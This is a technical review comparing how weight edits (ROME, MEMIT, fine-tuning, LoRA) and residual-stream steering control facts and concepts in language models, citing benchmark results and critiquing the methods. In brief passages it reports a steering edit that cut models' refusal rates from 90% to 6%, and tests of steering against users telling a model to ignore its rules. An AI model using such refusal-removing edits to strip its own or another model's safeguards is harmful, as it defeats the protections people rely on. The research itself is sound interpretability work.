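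Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt. They calculated how much each layer's attention module and feed-forward network raised the log-probability of the new and old answers, then subtracted the same figures for the unedited model. In both GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and later layers promoted the new answer most, while attention and feed-forward networks together suppressed the old one. Feed-forward networks promoted the new answer slightly in LLaMA2-7B and hardly at all in GPT2-XL.

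In-context editing leaves the weights alone but produced a similar pattern, so late attention may be how the model usually brings any fact to the end of a prompt. The method also only divides each run's output among the model's components. The researchers didn't copy or remove a component's contribution to test whether the edit depended on it.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) intervened in the edited weights rather than in later components. They trained a mask that sets some entries of an edited W_down to zero, and required the same mask to reverse many edits. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 separate edits. An edit counted as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one.

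| Method | Model | Entries removed | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

The ROME mask also reversed edits to types of fact it was not trained on, 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. This is good evidence that edits to different facts depend on some of the same entries, and it shows that the old answer was still available to the model.

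The researchers used the logit lens to measure how much each component raised the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the contribution of the edited feed-forward network from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention in later layers also contributed much more. In Llama, attention's contribution rose most in layers 19 to 21. Later feed-forward networks mostly behaved similarly for the old and new answers. Applying the mask removed the large rises in attention's contribution.

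Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits work through "overattention", meaning that later heads attend too strongly to the edited signal. Their measurements don't establish this. The logit lens measures attention's contribution to the answer, which depends on both where heads attend and what they copy. A head whose attention to the name was unchanged would still add more of the new answer if the edit had put more of it there. The mask also weakens the signal at its source, so the later contributions would shrink whichever components mattered most. Freezing the attention shares in an edited model, as Cheng and colleagues did in a steered one, would help separate changes in where heads attend from changes in what they copy.

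The researchers also kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They interpret this as a sign that the edits depend on the shared mechanism. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, since removing a tenth of a matrix might cause many edits written into it to fail.

### When the old fact returns

Later attention can also work against an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies "superficial editing", in which an edited model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one after certain opening text, such as a question that mentions the old answer. With three kinds of opening text, a ROME-edited Llama-3-8B model gave the old answer in 38% to 62% of cases. These rates don't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers built the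 dataset from cases where at least one of three editing methods had failed this way.

One experiment ran the edited model with and without the opening text, then copied the residual stream from the run with the text into the run without it, at one token and one layer. Copying at the last token of the subject had an effect mainly in earlier layers, where it made the new answer less probable. Copying at the last token of the prompt had an effect in later layers, where it could make the old answer more probable than the new one.

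Xie and colleagues then found the heads whose output favoured the old answer and set that output to zero. In the ROME-edited Llama model, the probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, while that of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the drop was 16 to 25 percentage points and the rise was 3 to 14. These heads therefore account for only part of the reversal.

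The researchers believe that the heads hold the original knowledge, but a simpler possibility is that they copy it from the prompt. The three kinds of opening text repeat the old answer, ask about it, or give its Wikipedia summary. Heads that copy earlier words could therefore bring the old answer to the end of the prompt even if an edit had erased it from the weights. Openings that bring back the old answer without mentioning it would be a better test of what the heads store.

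### From a weight edit to a steering method

Cao and colleagues used their analysis of weight edits to design a residual-stream method, MEGA. It collects activations from prompts for the old and new answers, compresses them to 512 dimensions, and learns a function Ah + b that maps one set onto the other. While the model runs, MEGA applies this function across a range of middle and later layers, at the point where attention output joins the residual stream. A separate detector turns MEGA on only for relevant prompts.

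The tests used 120 edits from each of two datasets. On CounterFact, MEGA averaged 0.96 in GPT2-XL and 0.95 in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 0.62 and 0.69 for the best weight edits. Most of that lead came from prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. On the other three measures (success, rephrased questions and unrelated facts), MEGA averaged 0.93 in both models, while the best weight edits averaged 0.89 and 0.92. On the second dataset, which tests related facts and multi-step questions, MEGA scored higher than ROME in GPT2-XL (0.50 against 0.40) but lower in LLaMA2-7B (0.42 against 0.50).

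SAKE, an older method that steers only the last layer, scored 0.93 and 0.91 on CounterFact. Using attribution to choose where to steer therefore helped a little on that dataset but wasn't essential. MEGA's success also can't prove that ROME uses the same layers, because a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored.

Cao and colleagues had almost what is needed to compare the two families: weight edits and a steering method, MEGA, for the same facts in the same models. But they applied their attribution method only to the four existing editing methods, so we don't know whether MEGA promotes the new answer through the same later components as ROME.

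### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have traced a weight edit and a steering vector for the same concept through the same model. *Weight Patching* uses one internal direction to compare steering with restored weights, but it mainly aims to find the earlier components that produce the direction.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* gives indirect evidence that a behaviour can have more than one route to the output. Storing a steering edit against refusal in the weights of five models cut their average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning then raised it to 61%. Yet across all the experiments, which also covered brevity, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights. It seems to have brought refusal back mostly by a new route, which the researchers didn't trace, rather than by rebuilding the old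 weights. However, the 0.4% measure counts every possible input pattern equally, so it could understate how much a small weight change writes along the old direction if that change responds strongly to the relevant requests.

Han and colleagues' emotion edits would suit a direct comparison of fine-tuning and steering, because they fine-tuned only W_down in one layer and could steer at the same layer. All later weights would then be identical in the original, fine-tuned and steered models. One could run all three on the same text, find the circuit for each edit, and test whether the fine-tuning circuit can also carry the steering vector's effect. A second fine-tuning run and a steering vector for happiness would serve as controls.

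Including a steering vector equal to the average shift from fine-tuning would also help. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* builds its vectors this way. Fine-tuning and steering would then have the same average Δh on the texts used to build the vector, so any difference between their circuits would have to come from how the fine-tuning shift varies between tokens. Layer 20 of Llama-3-8B would be a better place for the test than layer 30, because only one layer after layer 30 remains for the circuits to differ in.

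## Which family controls a concept better?

In tests by Han and colleagues, SAEs and steering vectors changed the emotion of a text far more often than neuron editing or fine-tuning did. In broader tests with other concepts, the methods rank differently, and how researchers trained an edit usually matters more than which family it belongs to.

### The emotion tests

To score an edit, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 compare text the model wrote before and after the edit, rating the degree of emotion in each from 0 to 10. The ratings can depend on which text comes first, so the researchers repeated the comparison in the other order and averaged the results. An edit succeeded if it raised the rating. The table gives success rates in percent, with a dash where the researchers found no SAE feature for the emotions.

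| Model and layer | SAE | Steering vector | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 73.48 | 61.73 | 46.56 | 36.19 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 97.54 | 82.76 | 34.48 | 25.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | – | 100 | 37.93 | 38.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 95.57 | 47.29 | 48.28 | 26.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | – | 98.52 | 45.32 | 26.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | – | 100 | 45.81 | 33.50 |

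The residual-stream methods control concepts better in almost every case. The exception is layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering did no better than neuron editing and succeeded half as often as the SAE. Which residual-stream method does better also depends on the emotion. In layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, steering beat the SAE for happiness, 84% to 65%, but lost to it for the other five emotions.

The paper describes all these figures as averages over six emotions, but that may be true only of the first row. Every figure in the other rows matches, to within a hundredth of a point, a whole number of successes out of 203 (97.54%, for example, is 198 out of 203). Averages over six sets of texts would rarely all match such fractions, so these rows may cover just one emotion. If so, neuron editing beat steering in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B by only two texts.

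People who checked 800 of GPT-4's verdicts agreed with about 92% of them. This suggests that the verdicts were mostly sound, but the test is lenient because a rise of half a point counts as much as a rise of nine. The test also has no control edit. Rewording a text at random would sometimes raise its rating, perhaps almost half the time, so neuron editing's success rate of 46.56% may not mean that it adds any emotion. The published prompt covers only emotion, so a text could succeed even if it made less sense than before.

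Fine-tuning was at a disadvantage. The researchers trained one matrix in one layer, and they acknowledge that their simple dataset may partly explain the poor results. They tuned the strength of the other three methods on a validation set but don't mention doing so for fine-tuning, where they could have multiplied the trained change ΔW by a constant.

### Does an edit change more than one word?

Han and colleagues also tested whether strengthening anger affects words other than "anger". They used the prompt "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel" and averaged the probability of each word over the next 20 tokens. The table shows the factor by which each edit changed these probabilities.

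| Words | Neuron editing | SAE | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 7.3 | 1,100 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms: rage, irritation, fury, mad | 1.8 | 220 | 8.8 |
| Related: frustration, argument, resentment, yelling | 0.99 | 54 | 20 |
| Opposites: calmness, joy, contentment, happy | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated: banana, laptop, galaxy, violin | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The researchers conclude that neuron editing captures a text pattern, while the SAE captures the concept. They count neuron editing as failing on synonyms, even though it made the synonyms 80% more probable and the unrelated words less than half as probable. But the generated text supports their conclusion. After neuron editing, the model still wrote about feeling "great" and ready for the day, whereas with the SAE it wrote about being frustrated by a lack of sleep.

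The SAE edit was much stronger than the others, so its large effect on synonyms is weak evidence of how broad the edit is. Neuron editing and steering make a better comparison because they raised the probability of "anger" by similar factors. Steering made the related words 20 times as probable, while neuron editing left their probability unchanged.

Neuron editing selects neurons by their effect on the probability of the word "anger", but this can't fully explain the result, because the researchers found the SAE feature with nearly the same score. The test covers only one emotion and one reported prompt, and it leaves out fine-tuning. It is evidence that neuron editing can be narrow, but it doesn't show whether other weight edits are.

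### An apparent gain in general ability

Edits can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, so Han and colleagues ran five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning on models edited in their deep layers. In Llama-3-8B, every edit raised the average score, from 63.4% to between 64.3% and 66.6%.

The whole gain comes from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The unedited model scored 60%, and the four edited models scored 75% to 79%. It is unlikely that four different ways of editing emotion all improved common sense by 15 points or more. More likely, the unedited and edited models were scored differently, since researchers can calculate HellaSwag accuracy with or without a correction for the length of each ending.

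On the other four tests, neuron editing lowered the average score by 0.6 points, fine-tuning by 0.7, steering by 1.0 and the SAE by 2.6. In Gemma-2-2B, where the HellaSwag baseline looks normal, the average over all five tests fell by 0.2 points with neuron editing, 0.4 with fine-tuning, 1.2 with steering and 0.9 with the SAE.

The residual-stream edits therefore reduce ability more in both models. They may control emotion better partly because they are stronger edits, and comparing the methods at an equal loss of ability would show whether this is true. Strength can't fully explain the difference, though, because steering in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B reduced ability the most in that model but controlled emotion no better than neuron editing.

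### A test with hundreds of concepts

*AxBench* sets a harder task. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to follow it while bringing in a concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, as would happen with a model that repeats "anger" endlessly.

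Wu and colleagues, who also built the benchmark, later used it to compare trained edits. They trained vectors, LoRAs and LoReFT edits with three objectives:

- **Language modelling** makes responses that contain the concept more probable.
- **BiPO**, an older method, favours those responses over ordinary ones but discourages large departures from the original model.
- **RePS**, their own method, drops that restraint and also trains the edit to suppress the concept.

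The table includes the original benchmark's scores for SAEs and mean-difference vectors. The smaller models were tested on 500 concepts per column. The two largest were tested on 100 and wrote longer answers, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the smaller models.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
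|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | – | – |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
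| LoRA, language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Neither family controls concepts better overall. With RePS training, LoRA beat the vector in the smallest model, and the vector beat LoRA in the two largest. LoReFT writes to the residual stream, as the vector does, but it did worst of the three in the largest model. Wu and colleagues caution that LoRA and LoReFT might do better with a longer search for good settings.

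Scores vary more within the residual-stream family than between the two families. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a vector trained with BiPO scored 0.199, while one trained with RePS scored 0.756. Both edits add a constant vector to the residual stream, so the difference comes from the training method.

Prompting, which belongs to neither family, did best in every model except the smallest, but it is easier to defeat. Wu and colleagues tested models that had to avoid certain behaviour while users told them to ignore that rule. In Gemma-3-12B, a RePS vector scored 0.870, and a prompt placed before the user's request scored 0.427. The vector's advantage depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.952 in one layer and 0.518 in another, compared with 0.561 for the prompt. The researchers did not run this test on LoRA, so we don't know whether it would resist such attacks as well.

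### Why SAEs did so much worse

SAEs came first in the emotion tests but near the bottom in *AxBench*. One likely reason is stricter scoring. Another is that the trained methods learned from examples of the desired answers, and the SAEs did not.

The choice of feature probably matters too. The benchmark took its concepts from the standard labels, and a feature that detects apple trees won't necessarily make the model write about them. Han and colleagues instead chose features by their effect on the output.

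*Steering LLMs?* tested whether better labels would help. The researchers used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active elsewhere. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate strength for each.

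In Gemma-2-9B, with labels from several forums, the SAE scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better. Random features with their old labels scored as poorly as before. The features that the new procedure chose beat random ones even with their old labels, so the gain came partly from choosing features that steer well.

This result shows that SAEs were underestimated, but not that they perform as well as LoRA. The SAE was scored on introducing popular forum topics, while the LoRA scores came from the original concepts. The forum topics seem easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. A fair comparison would train a LoRA on the same topics.

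### The same training for weights and vectors

*Why Steering Works* comes closest to separating the effect of the method family from the effect of training. The researchers trained W_down in one layer, a LoRA on the same matrix, and a steering vector, all with the same objectives. They also introduced SPLIT, an objective that rewards a preference for the concept up to a set margin and keeps answers with and without the concept probable so that the model remains useful.

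The table gives their scores on ten *AxBench* concepts. The unedited models scored 0.50 (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.47 (Qwen2.5-7B).

| Training | Gemma: W_down | Gemma: LoRA | Gemma: vector | Qwen: W_down | Qwen: LoRA | Qwen: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean difference) | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |
| BiPO-style | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| Language modelling | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
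| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

In Gemma, the choice of training mattered far more than the kind of edit. The three kinds of edit scored within 0.1 of one another whenever the training was the same, and differences that small may be noise because each score covers only 80 test examples. BiPO-style training barely improved on the unedited model, whether it changed weights or a vector. The kind of edit mattered more in Qwen, where the vector scored highest with every objective and led W_down by as much as 0.45, with language modelling.

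These results also help explain why fine-tuning did so badly in the emotion tests. In these experiments too, the researchers trained only W_down in one layer, and they used 64 training examples per concept, far fewer than Han and colleagues had. So neither the single matrix nor the number of texts is enough to explain the poor emotion results. The kind of text and the lack of a strength setting are more plausible explanations.

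### What happens as the strength grows

*Why Steering Works* also measured how each edit's effects change with its strength. For each instruction, the researchers took one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, the two measures are

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)
utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the concept. Utility is meant to measure whether the model can still write a sensible answer of either kind. If an edit changes the probabilities of the two kinds of answer from 3% and 1% to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 and utility falls from −3.2 to −4.6.

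The researchers then multiplied each trained edit, whether a weight change or a vector, by a range of strengths. All three kinds of edit produced similarly shaped curves. Preference first changed roughly in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a strength of zero and fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. A method can therefore look better at controlling a concept only because it was applied at a higher strength.

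Their explanation is that a strong edit pushes the internal state outside the region the model encountered in training, so later layers can no longer process it properly. A formula based on this idea fits the curves closely, but the formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers, so it could fit many smooth curves. The utility measure is also imperfect, because it falls whenever the model moves towards a third answer, even a good one.

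### How stable is the order?

Two methods can rank differently from one study to the next. With RePS training in Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues found that a vector scored 0.892 and LoRA scored 0.631 on the layer-20 concepts. In *Why Steering Works*, LoRA scored 1.65 and the vector scored 1.56 in the same model. The first study used 500 concepts and applied LoRA to four layers, and the second used ten concepts and one layer.

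Other comparisons are just as mixed. Steer2Edit's weight edits beat steering, whereas the post-block adapters nearly matched full fine-tuning. Someone choosing a method would learn more by testing both kinds of edit on their own model and concept, with the same training data and with strengths set so that both reduce general ability by the same amount.
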